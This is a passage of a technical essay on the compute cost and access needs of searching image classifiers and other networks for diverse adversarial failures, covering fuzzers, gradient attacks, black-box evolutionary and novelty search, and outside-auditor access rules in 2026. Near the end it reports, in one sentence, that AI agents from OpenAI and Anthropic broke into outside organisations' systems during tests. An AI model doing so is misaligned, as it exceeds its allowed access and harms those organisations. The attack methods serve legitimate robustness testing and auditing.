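A graphics card works most efficiently on many images at once, and the 120-millisecond figure probably doesn't reflect that efficiency. At 120 milliseconds per image, seven days would allow only about four passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Rozsa and colleagues made about 25 passes when they retrained GoogLeNet. If VGG-16's training also took 25, the card spent about 20 milliseconds per image, even though training does more work on each one.

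Searches toward wrong classes are easy to batch because they don't depend on one another. A tester can put 32 copies of a photograph in a batch and move each toward a different class. Searches for unused neurons are harder to batch because each result changes the list of neurons that remain, so 32 searches run in parallel may activate many of the same neurons.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) helps estimate the speed of newer hardware. It estimated that running AutoAttack on a million images would take several months on an RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020, with batches of 32. Each month would be 2.6 seconds per image, so three to six months would be roughly 8 to 16 seconds per image. At 120 milliseconds per pass, AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD alone could take 108 seconds per image, with 100 steps for each of nine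 classes.

This suggests that each pass takes around 12 milliseconds, but only as an order of magnitude, because the networks are different and AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Data-centre cards are faster still. A faster card divides every time in the table by the same factor, so a search over 1,000 classes still takes about 100 times as long as one over ten if everything else is equal.

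Lower numerical precision is another way to save time, but it can weaken the search. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that AutoAttack was significantly stronger against models that link images and text when it used 32-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones.

### How long DeepXplore took

Measured times for covering neurons are much shorter than one step per neuron would suggest. Pei and colleagues timed DeepXplore on a laptop with a GTX 1070 and averaged the results over ten runs. The last column gives the time to a first failure at the fastest and slowest of five step sizes.

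| Dataset | Seeds | Time to full coverage, range over three networks | Time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 6.6 to 7.6 seconds | 0.19 to 0.65 seconds |
| ImageNet | 35 | 42.7 to 45.3 seconds | 1.06 to 9.3 seconds |
| Udacity driving | 12 | 9.8 to 12.3 seconds | 0.50 to 0.55 seconds |
| Malicious PDFs | 6 | 23.2 to 31.1 seconds | 0.16 to 0.22 seconds |
| Android apps | 16 | 152.9 to 196.4 seconds | 7.65 seconds |

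For the three image and driving datasets, "full coverage" leaves out the fully connected layers, which contained neurons that were very hard to activate. In VGG-16, these layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, or 62% of the total, so DeepXplore had to cover only the other 5,696.

At 120 milliseconds per step, one step for each of these would still take more than 11 minutes, but DeepXplore needed 43.6 seconds. It could take at most about 360 steps in that time, so each step covered about 16 new neurons on average. A photograph activates many neurons that the search wasn't aiming at, so a neuron search copes with large networks better than the formula suggests. The exception is neurons that are hard to activate, and Pei and colleagues didn't measure how long those would take.

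The number of steps also depends on the settings. On ImageNet, finding the first failure took 9.3 seconds with a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds with a step size of 10, and 6.66 seconds with a step size of 100. Very small steps reach a failure slowly, and very large ones can jump past it. Raising the weight given to unused neurons from 0.5 to 3 had a smaller effect, increasing the time on ImageNet from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds.

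DeepXplore slowed down most when the networks were nearly identical. It took an average of 453.8 steps to find a disagreement between two LeNet-1 networks whose training differed by five epochs, and 210 steps when the difference was 40 epochs. For two networks the size of VGG-16, a search that reached the 1,000-step limit without finding a disagreement would take four minutes per seed, at 120 milliseconds per pass through each network.

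### Time per failure and time per wrong label

Guo and colleagues measured the average time that DeepXplore and DLFuzz took to produce each failure. They give a single average per dataset for DeepXplore, presumably because it runs all three networks together.

| Network | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.71 seconds | 0.56 seconds | −21% |
| LeNet-4 | 0.71 seconds | 0.63 seconds | −10% |
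| LeNet-5 | 0.71 seconds | 0.59 seconds | −17% |
| VGG-16 | 10.47 seconds | 3.45 seconds | −67% |
| VGG-19 | 10.47 seconds | 3.66 seconds | −65% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.47 seconds | 16.70 seconds | +59% |

DLFuzz was 20.11% faster on average, including ResNet-50, where it took 59.42% longer. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time DLFuzz spends choosing among ResNet-50's 94,056 neurons. The formula above leaves out this selection time.

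Running times from different papers are hard to compare. Pei and colleagues reported between 1 and 9.3 seconds for DeepXplore's first failure on ImageNet, and Guo and colleagues measured 10.47 seconds per failure on the same model of graphics card. The two papers may have used different settings, or the second figure may include time spent on seeds that produced no failure.

Lee and colleagues gave each method a fixed amount of time and counted the altered images. Dividing the time by the count gives the time per image, here for Adapt and TensorFuzz. Both methods were guided by neuron coverage and ran on a GTX 1080, but TensorFuzz doesn't compute gradients.

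| Network | Neurons | Adapt, per altered image | TensorFuzz, per altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 19 ms | 8 ms |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 17 ms | 7 ms |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 299 ms | 237 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 94,123 | 425 ms | 390 ms |

Lee and colleagues describe TensorFuzz as 1.7 times faster than Adapt on average, but most of that advantage comes from the small networks. On ResNet-50, TensorFuzz produced only 9% more images in the same time. Adapt uses each gradient for three images, which reduces the gradient computation per image, and both tools also spend time tracking coverage. Despite its speed, TensorFuzz found no failures on any of the four networks.

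For a tester who wants variety, the time per new wrong label matters more. Adapt found 265 pairs of a photograph and a wrong label on VGG-19 in ten hours, or one every 136 seconds. It found one every 110 seconds on LeNet-5 and one every 40 minutes on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, 100 steps toward one chosen class would take 12 seconds at 120 milliseconds each. If VGG-19 were equally fast, a search that targeted one class at a time would match Adapt even if only about one attempt in eleven succeeded. Nobody has measured the success rate under Adapt's limit on image changes, so this estimate is only a reason to run the comparison.

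### How long attacks take

The number of steps and restarts can affect an attack's running time more than the network does. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) timed several attacks on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images with one graphics card. A long PGD attack took about 18 hours for one perturbation size. Another gradient attack, CW, took 55 hours, and the paper's own method took 150. DeepFool, the fastest but weakest attack, finished in under a minute.

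AutoAttack is slow because it combines four attacks and tries nine target classes in two of them. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds on Swin-B, an image transformer, which was 25 to 32 times as long as the single attacks, which took between 688 and 878 seconds.

*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies the targeted version of PGD as AutoAttack's main bottleneck. This attack needed about 4,310 backward passes to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image, and about 5,660 for a network trained on adversarial examples. The standard settings allow at most 900 steps per image, so these totals probably count batches.

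In the same paper, running a fast attack first made AutoAttack up to twice as fast. This works because AutoAttack needs only one failure per image and can skip the slower attacks once it finds one. A tester who wants every wrong label has to keep searching after the first failure, so AutoAttack's published times underestimate how long a search for diverse failures takes.

Counting passes makes such comparisons less dependent on hardware. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) does this, assuming that each iteration takes about the same compute for every method. Its attack saves passes by dropping images that are hard to attack, which is sensible for estimating robust accuracy but could miss rare kinds of failure.

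### Searches that sample their targets

A search without a list of targets scales best, because the compute per step depends only on the size of the network. Ordinary PGD, DeepXplore and the random starting directions of Tashiro and colleagues work this way, but they don't control which wrong label they produce. A search that targets each wrong class in turn is practical with ten classes, but with 1,000 its users reduced the number of both photographs and target classes.

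| Search on ImageNet | Photographs | Wrong classes targeted per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold, to make training images | 15,000 | 20 of 999 |
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | 1,000 | 9 of 999 |
| MALT, timing experiment | Five samples of 200 | 9 of 999, chosen from 100 |
| DLFuzz | 20 per network | 4 of 999, in one combined gradient |

Limiting the search greatly reduces the computation. Rozsa and colleagues computed 300,000 hot/cold directions. Aiming all 1.28 million training images at every wrong class would have taken about 4,300 times as many. Melamed and colleagues' method needs up to 100 gradients to rank the candidates. At 100 steps per attack, pursuing the best nine takes another 900 gradients, while pursuing all 999 would take 99,900.

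Recent evaluations reduce computation further. Because computing resources were limited, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a smaller test set and a lower step limit, which together cut the gradient steps in each PGD run to a tenth. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* kept only two of AutoAttack's loss functions.

Most of these methods keep the classes that already score highest or look easiest to reach, so they systematically miss the less likely labels. A tester could instead divide the classes among the photographs. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so aiming each photograph at 20 different wrong classes would cover every pair of a true class and a wrong class once. That takes one million gradients, or about 33 hours at 120 milliseconds each, compared with 69 days for trying every class on every photograph. Each pair would get only one attempt, so a failure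 would be weak evidence that the network never makes that mistake.

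## Where gradients and internals are unavailable

The times in the previous section assume that the tester can run a backward pass. Many testers can't, either because the network's owner doesn't allow it or because some step between the input and the output has no useful gradient. The owner can solve the first problem by granting access, but the second remains even for developers testing their own networks.

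### What each method needs

| Method | What it reads from the network |
|---|---|
| Hot/cold, MultiTargeted, AutoAttack's targeted attacks | Logits and gradients |
| DeepXplore | Probabilities, activations and gradients of at least two comparable networks |
| DLFuzz, Adapt | Activations and gradients of one network |
| BayesWarp | Probabilities, and gradients once per seed |
| DeepHunter, TensorFuzz | Predicted labels and activations; some coverage measures also need training data |
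| DLV, Reluplex, α,β-CROWN | Full weights and architecture |

DeepXplore needs access to the internals of several networks, which is the hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory. Pei and colleagues suggest comparing self-driving cars from companies such as Google, Tesla and GM, but each company would have to open its network's internals for a test that also involves its rivals. A single developer can instead train several networks itself, but they may share mistakes.

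Fuzzers can use activations instead of gradients, but even activations may be unavailable. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that testers often have neither the internals nor the training data, especially when a third party supplies a proprietary model. Some measures can be computed without the training data itself. For k-multisection coverage, a supplier could share each neuron's minimum and maximum activation over the training set without sharing the images. For surprise coverage, the supplier would also need to share the activations of the training images.

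An owner who keeps the weights private can still run a gradient search for the tester, but having the owner run proofs works less well. The tester can check any failure the owner's verifier finds with one forward pass, but if the owner reports that no failure exists, the tester has to trust the report or obtain the weights and repeat the proof.

### Models behind an API

An application programming interface (API) lets customers send inputs to a model on the owner's servers and receive its outputs. According to Casper and colleagues, the known outside audits of leading proprietary models had mostly relied on API access as of January 2024. Outside researchers' access varied by developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). By November 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google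 DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had done so only for less advanced ones. The indicator lists no public weights for Anthropic, but records that the company gave one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, employee-level access in 2024.

Nothing mathematical prevents a model's owner from providing gradients, since the owner computed them throughout training. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 (train it further on their own examples) through an API. Its servers used the model's weights without showing them to the customers. An API that returned input gradients would work the same way.

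An API can also hide which part of a system failed. Casper and colleagues note that testers can't study input and output filters separately from the model. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the model may have misread it or a filter may have blocked it. A tester who sees only the refusals would put them in the same failure category even if they had different causes.

### Models inside phone apps

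Developers often put a network inside an app so that users' data never leaves the phone. The tester then has the whole model as a file, but may still be unable to run a gradient search. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied TensorFlow Lite, the most popular format for networks on smartphones. A TensorFlow Lite file contains the architecture and weights, but the software that runs it offers no way to compute gradients or read intermediate outputs.

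Researchers searched 173,905 Android apps, found 674 that contained the relevant software, and extracted 244 models. They then tried to convert each model back to PyTorch, which supports backward passes, through ONNX, a common exchange format. Existing tools succeeded for only 16 of the 244.

Many of the errors came from optimisations for phones. Developers commonly quantise a network, storing its numbers as integers from 0 to 255 instead of as 32-bit floating-point numbers. PyTorch has no backward pass for operations on these integers. Other models contained operations that exist only in TensorFlow Lite, or custom ones that the conversion tools didn't recognise.

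Zhou and colleagues built a tool, REOM, that prunes or translates the troublesome operations. It converted 92.6% of the models, usually with outputs very close to the originals'. Attacks that used the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time. Attacks developed on a similar substitute model succeeded against the real one 10.23% of the time, even with perturbations a hundred times as large. Black-box tests of a phone model can therefore badly underestimate how easily it fails.

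On iPhones, testers may not be able to get even a model's weights. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) reports that testers can extract only the structure of models in Apple's Core ML format, so its attack uses a matching model in another format whose weights are available. The paper calls TensorFlow Lite models "white-box" because their weights can be extracted, while Zhou and colleagues call them black-box until someone restores their gradients.

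An app's developer normally still has the trainable version of the model and can search that. But the phone version has rounded weights, and the rounding may cause failures that the original doesn't have. The developer should at least run every failure found, and the seeds that produced none, through the phone version too, since this takes only forward passes.

### Steps without a slope

Rounding is also a mathematical obstacle. In an invented example, an app rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before a network sees it. One pixel has a value of 52, so the network receives 50. The network classifies the image correctly while this margin is positive, where $z$ is the rounded value:

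$$m = 0.5 - 0.02\,(z - 50)$$

Raising the pixel from 52 to 53 changes nothing, because both values round to 50. The exact gradient is zero, so a gradient search doesn't move. But a value of 75 rounds to 80, which gives a margin of −0.1, and the model misclassifies the input.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a way around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The search rounds normally in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged. In the example this gives a slope of −0.02, so the search brightens the pixel until it reaches 75. They used the same substitution to get past a defence that compressed images as JPEG files before classifying them. The method needs a smooth function that behaves roughly like the real step, and the search direction gets worse the more the two differ.

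A simulator is harder to replace. Testers of driving systems often want to change a scene rather than individual pixels, for example by adding rain or moving a pedestrian. If $s$ is one such setting, $x_i$ is a pixel and $L$ measures how close the network is to failing, the search needs

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial s}$$

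To search over rain intensity with gradients, we need to know how fast the network's output changes with each pixel and how fast each pixel changes as the rain gets heavier. The first comes from the network, but the second has to come from the simulator. This is why DeepXplore's image rules leave out snow and rain. Tests that run for several seconds are harder still, because each steering decision changes the next image, so the search also needs to know how steering changes the car's motion.

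A tester can estimate gradients by changing one setting at a time. For a scene with three settings, each step takes only four runs, one as a baseline and one for each setting. The estimate fails if the result jumps, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the network's input changes abruptly.

### Text and file features

Some inputs can't change slightly. An Android app's manifest either contains an entry or doesn't, so each feature is 0 or 1, while a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change that no real app can make. Suppose that a malware detector's score depends on two entries, $a$ and $b$:

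$$\text{score} = 2 - 3\max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

The detector calls the app malicious if the score is positive. An app with neither entry scores 2, and both slopes are zero because $a+b-1$ is −1. Adding either entry alone leaves the score at 2. Adding both lowers it to −1, so the detector calls the malicious app harmless, but the zero gradient doesn't direct the search toward adding either entry.

Real detectors can be easier than this: adding whole entries was enough for DeepXplore to make all three Android networks fail.

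Gradient-based search is harder for text because words are discrete. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model has a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a step along it usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Casper and colleagues list several responses, including replacing the sampling of text with a smooth approximation, moving the altered embedding back to that of a real word, and using the gradient to choose which word swaps to try.

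An invented three-word vocabulary shows how the last two differ. The current word has the embedding (0, 0), the other words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gradient is (0.3, 0.2). One step reaches (0.3, 0.2), where the nearest word is still the original, so moving to the nearest word undoes the step. A swap search instead multiplies the gradient by the full change in embedding for each replacement. This predicts gains of 0.3 and 0.2, so it tries the word at (1, 0) first. It then needs a forward pass to measure the swap's actual effect, because the gradient is only reliable for small changes.

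Testers can also avoid text by changing a hidden layer's activations directly. Casper and colleagues consider these latent space attacks especially useful for language models because activations vary smoothly. They argue that withstanding such attacks gives stronger assurance than withstanding changes to inputs. But a successful attack may produce activations that no sentence could cause, so a tester collecting real failures still has to look for text that triggers the same failure. Huang and colleagues met a similar problem when they used DLV to search hidden layers of image classifiers.

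### Gradients that mislead

A useless gradient can make a weak network look strong without producing the error message that a missing gradient would. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose developers claimed that they withstood attackers with white-box access. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which are missing or wrong because of a step like rounding, change randomly from one run to the next, or become too small or too large to use. After adapting their attacks, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

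Averaging random gradients over many runs lets the search follow the direction that helps on average, but it multiplies the compute needed for each step by the number of runs.

Any tester can look for signs that a gradient search is failing. One is that a single large gradient step works better than many small ones, and another is that random guessing finds failures the gradient search misses. The clearest check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. A search that may change every pixel by any amount could turn a 9 into a genuine 4, so if the network still classifies the image as a 9, the search isn't working.

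This matters even more for a tester counting failure categories. If searches toward nine wrong digits produce only seven labels, the other two may be hard to reach, or the gradient toward them may be useless. Running the unlimited search toward each missing label takes little compute and helps distinguish these cases. The scaled logits that Croce and Hein describe could hide every category at once.

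### The case for giving auditors more access

Where permission is the only obstacle, owners could grant white-box access, and Casper and colleagues argue that for serious audits they should. They note that many black-box attacks use a large number of queries to estimate a gradient that the owner could easily compute more precisely. They also argue that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems even in a system that the public will only ever use as a black box, because the failures exist whether or not users can see the weights.

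Casper and colleagues' point about variety is the most relevant to diverse failures. Against language models, black-box methods often produce attacks in natural language, while gradient methods produce strings that look like nonsense to a person. An auditor limited to black-box methods would probably never find these strings. The reverse is also true, which is a reason to use both, as Casper and colleagues say. They also concede that some black-box methods are competitive on language models and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks.

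Casper and colleagues also claim that an auditor who sees only outputs can find a failure but can't rule one out. Their example is a chatbot that adapts its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to users who call themselves liberal or conservative, but can't try every question. A white-box auditor can test whether the model's internal representations distinguish the two groups. If they don't, the model has no information it could use to adapt its answers. In practice the auditor can only show that a particular classifier failed to find the distinction, which is weaker evidence, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

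Developers can also prepare for black-box tests. If they know the questions, they can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

The argument that gradients find more kinds of failure is stronger than the evidence for it. For image classifiers, Casper and colleagues compare gradient attacks with unguided search, not with the best methods that use only outputs. BayesWarp found fewer wrong labels without its gradient-based map, but that result needs independent confirmation.

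### Objections about sufficiency, secrets and security

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit. Auditors can query an AI system repeatedly, use the same test whatever the system's design, and get results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper doesn't claim that black-box access is always enough, and discusses when auditors need more. Its position is therefore compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues propose, but auditors would have to explain why a particular test needs gradients or weights.

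In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if it is true, it has little bearing on access to gradients. Source code describes how to build and run a network but doesn't contain the learned weights, so an auditor can't search for failures with the code alone.

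The objection about leaks is more serious. A stolen model could cost its developer a fortune and help people who want to misuse it. Casper and colleagues answer with three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** An API gives auditors de facto white-box access without releasing the weights. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones.
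- **Physical.** Auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear facilities, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal.** Contracts forbid disclosure, and the law restricts conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the United States.

They argue that these measures could reduce the risk to about the level developers already accept from their own staff. Employees may even pose the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

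Casper and colleagues warn that an API meant to keep weights private can still reveal them indirectly. For example, an auditor who knows that an activation is 2, and sees that its product with a weight is 0.6, can work out that the weight is 0.3. Input gradients can also reveal weights. In a purely linear classifier, the gradient of a logit is the list of weights for that class, so ten backward passes would reveal all the weights of a ten-class model. Each query to a deep network reveals much less, but the owner still has to decide how many gradients are safe to return. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over specific requests, and regard the design of a secure and flexible API as an open problem. They also doubt that companies could hold outside auditors to secrecy as firmly as employees without supporting laws.

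### European law in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, or to check that the provider complies with the Act when the documents the Office has requested are insufficient. The Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

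The article itself mentions neither weights nor gradients, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

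The list doesn't include gradients, but anyone with the weights and suitable software can compute them. The Commission can therefore request enough access for every method in the table above. It must show that the request fits the evaluation's purpose. The experts must keep business secrets and follow security protocols, and the Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Casper and colleagues proposed similar safeguards.

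The power also covers only general-purpose models, not a digit classifier or the network inside a phone app. It belongs to the Commission, so it gives a university researcher or a company that buys a model no right to the model's internals.

### Voluntary access in late 2026

The other route is an invitation from the developer. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. That description doesn't mention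 weights, activations or gradients, although read literally it would include them, since some employees have access to all three.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month is even vaguer. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices, which a company could do without giving anyone access to its models' activations.

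OpenAI published its first terms, which cover four assessors, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. The details below come from the announcement as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

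| Assessor | Access |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Model internals, which its researchers analyse with their own software |
| METR | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, with its training and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment evaluations and their results |

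Only Goodfire's entry explicitly mentions internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. For the other entries, the word "checkpoint" doesn't establish whether testers can access internals, because a tester who can only sample a checkpoint's answers has black-box access, while one who can load the file can compute gradients. OpenAI had already given outside testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5, as it explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

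Critics say the terms fall short of the September pledge. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and that Transluce may use only models and documents that OpenAI has approved. METR said in October that people running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's.

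The companies' main worry is that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, a fear reported in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Casper and colleagues tried to address this worry. Proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's published protocols include sections on a secure on-site environment and on resolving disputes, both of which Casper and colleagues had recommended.

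Assessors can at least report what they were unable to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. When a search finds few kinds of failure, readers need to know whether the assessor could follow gradients toward rare failures or only sample the model's answers.

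## Finding diverse failures from outputs alone

A tester who sees only a model's outputs can still estimate its gradient by changing each input number slightly in turn and comparing the new output with the original. Many ImageNet classifiers take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, so this method takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient.

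The gap is smaller if the model returns a probability for every class, because each query then shows how one colour value affects all 1,000 classes, while white-box access needs a separate backward pass for each class. For the first step toward all 999 wrong classes, black-box search needs about 150 queries for each backward pass in white-box search. After that step the images differ, so each class needs its own estimate.

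Queries can also cost money. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) report in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* that Aliyun's commercial image recognition service charged about $1.50 per 5,000 queries after a free trial. At that price, one estimated gradient costs about $45, and 100 steps toward a single wrong class cost about $4,500. The service also returned scores for at most five labels, so a search toward any other label would have had no score to guide it.

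Random changes avoid the estimate, but *DeepSearch* (2019) notes that random fuzzing often finds no adversarial example even after a huge number of queries. The search needs some guidance from the outputs.

### How evolutionary search replaces the gradient

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate changes, queries the model with each, and combines them into new candidates. It only requires a way to tell which of two candidates did better. The number of queries is the population size times the number of rounds, so it doesn't automatically grow with the number of pixels. However, larger images usually need more rounds.

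BMI-FGSM, the method that Lin and colleagues developed, uses differential evolution to guess the signs of the gradient. Each candidate is an image-sized array of 1s and −1s that gives a direction for every pixel value. To make a new candidate, the search picks three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$v = \mathrm{sign}\left(a + (b - c)\right)$$

Where $b$ and $c$ agree, their difference is zero and $v$ copies $a$. Where they disagree, the difference is 2 or −2, which outweighs $a$, so $v$ copies $b$. The new candidate takes about 90% of its values from $v$ and the rest from the candidate it may replace. The search applies both candidates to the image, queries the model and keeps the one with the lower value of

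$$\max_{i \ne t} p_i(x) - p_t(x)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. The value falls below zero once the model outputs the target label.

After a set number of rounds, the search moves the image a short way in the best direction and starts again with the best fifth of the candidates and new random ones. It tests each candidate at the full remaining distance that the perturbation limit allows, because tiny changes could leave the search stuck. Success on ImageNet fell from 98.6% to 70.3% without these larger trial changes, and to zero without the reused candidates.

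Lin and colleagues aimed each of 100 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images at all nine wrong classes, so the success rates on these two datasets also measure label diversity. On ImageNet, they aimed each of 100 photographs at one wrong class. The table gives success rates and average times. MI-FGSM takes repeated gradient sign steps with momentum, and ZOO estimates gradients for 128 values at a time by comparing nearby points.

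| Method | Reads | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Gradients | 100%; 0.2 seconds | 100%; under 0.1 seconds | 98.6%; 0.1 minutes |
| CW | Gradients | 100%; 34.0 seconds | 100%; 12.7 seconds | 98.6%; 12.0 minutes |
| BMI-FGSM | Probabilities | 98.2%; 23.7 seconds | 96.3%; 30.4 seconds | 93.2%; 19.5 minutes |
| ZOO | Probabilities | 97.8%; 87.4 seconds | 94.8%; 189.4 seconds | 21.6%; 230.9 minutes |

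With ten classes, working without gradients made BMI-FGSM miss only 2% to 4% of the wrong labels, but it took over 100 times as long per label as MI-FGSM. The CIFAR-10 comparison favors BMI-FGSM, which could change each value by up to 0.2, compared with 0.05 for MI-FGSM. At the average times in the table, trying all 999 wrong classes on one ImageNet photograph would take BMI-FGSM about two weeks and MI-FGSM less than two hours.

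The method's CIFAR-10 settings allow 100 candidates per round, 100 rounds per step and 20 steps, or about 200,000 queries. On ImageNet, when any wrong label counted as a failure, the first failure came after 861 rounds on average. With 100 candidates per round again, that is about 86,000 queries, fewer than a single full gradient estimate would need.

Lin and colleagues also compared BMI-FGSM with TensorFuzz, which uses activations to decide which inputs to save. TensorFuzz found a failure for 31.1% of the ImageNet photographs, and random testing found none. In this comparison, BMI-FGSM did better than TensorFuzz while using only output probabilities to steer its search.

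BMI-FGSM changed the Aliyun service's top label for 92% of 25 photographs, with a limit of 5,000 queries per photograph. Some of these changes may not be real failures. The service gives each photograph several labels and its scores don't add up to one, so a second correct label could have moved into first place.

### Rewarding novelty

Targeting each class in turn requires a list of labels, which Lin and colleagues didn't have for the Aliyun service. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced, doesn't need one. It rewards diverse behaviour instead of progress toward an objective, according to *Evolve to Inspire* (2025), which applies it to image generation. This can help a search leave regions that look promising but don't lead to the objective.

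Novelty search usually keeps an archive of earlier results and scores each candidate by its average distance from the $k$ most similar ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\left(b(x),\, b(\mu_i)\right)$$

Here $b(x)$ describes the behaviour that $x$ causes, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours and $d$ is a distance. For a classifier, $b(x)$ could be the list of class probabilities.

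In an invented example, the seed is a 9 and the classifier's only classes are the digits 9, 4 and 7. The archive holds two failures, and the search has two new candidates. The distance is the sum of the differences between probabilities, and $k$ is 2.

| Image | Probability of 9, 4 and 7 | Label | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived 1 | 0.45; 0.50; 0.05 | 4 | |
| Archived 2 | 0.40; 0.55; 0.05 | 4 | |
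| Candidate A | 0.35; 0.60; 0.05 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Candidate B | 0.70; 0.05; 0.25 | 9 | 0.95 |

A search that selects only for failures keeps A, a third input that the network misclassifies as "4". Novelty search keeps B instead because the network's output for B is unlike any in the archive, even though the network still classifies B correctly. Further changes to B may lead the network to misclassify it as a "7".

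The reward does not depend on whether the network fails or whether the image is readable. A tester therefore has to limit the perturbation, or the search could collect unusual outputs by making the digit unreadable. Lehman and Stanley later added local competition, in which each candidate competes with similar ones, to balance novelty against performance.

A two-stage novelty search can find both new wrong labels and new perturbations, and researchers have tried it on standard image classifiers. The first stage rewards unusual outputs and collects failure categories. Within each category, the second stage holds the wrong label fixed and rewards perturbations that differ from those already found. This compares failures with one another, whereas DeepXplore's diversity test measured each failure's distance from its seed.

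With a population of $P$, $g_1$ rounds in the first stage, $g_2$ rounds per category in the second and $c$ categories found, the number of queries for one seed is

$$Q = P\,(g_1 + c\,g_2)$$

With 100 candidates and 100 rounds per search, finding nine wrong digits takes 100,000 queries. If the first stage found 200 categories on an ImageNet photograph, the total would be about two million queries, which would cost $600 at Aliyun's price. The number of queries in the second stage depends on how many categories the first stage found, not on the total number of classes. But the second stage doesn't target labels that the first stage missed, so their absence is only weak evidence that the network can't produce them.

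Novelty search also suits tests in which gradients cannot be computed through a simulator. EvoDriver (Zilberman, Chan and Cheng, SEAMS 2026) uses it to evolve test suites for autonomous vehicles.

### Disagreement without gradients

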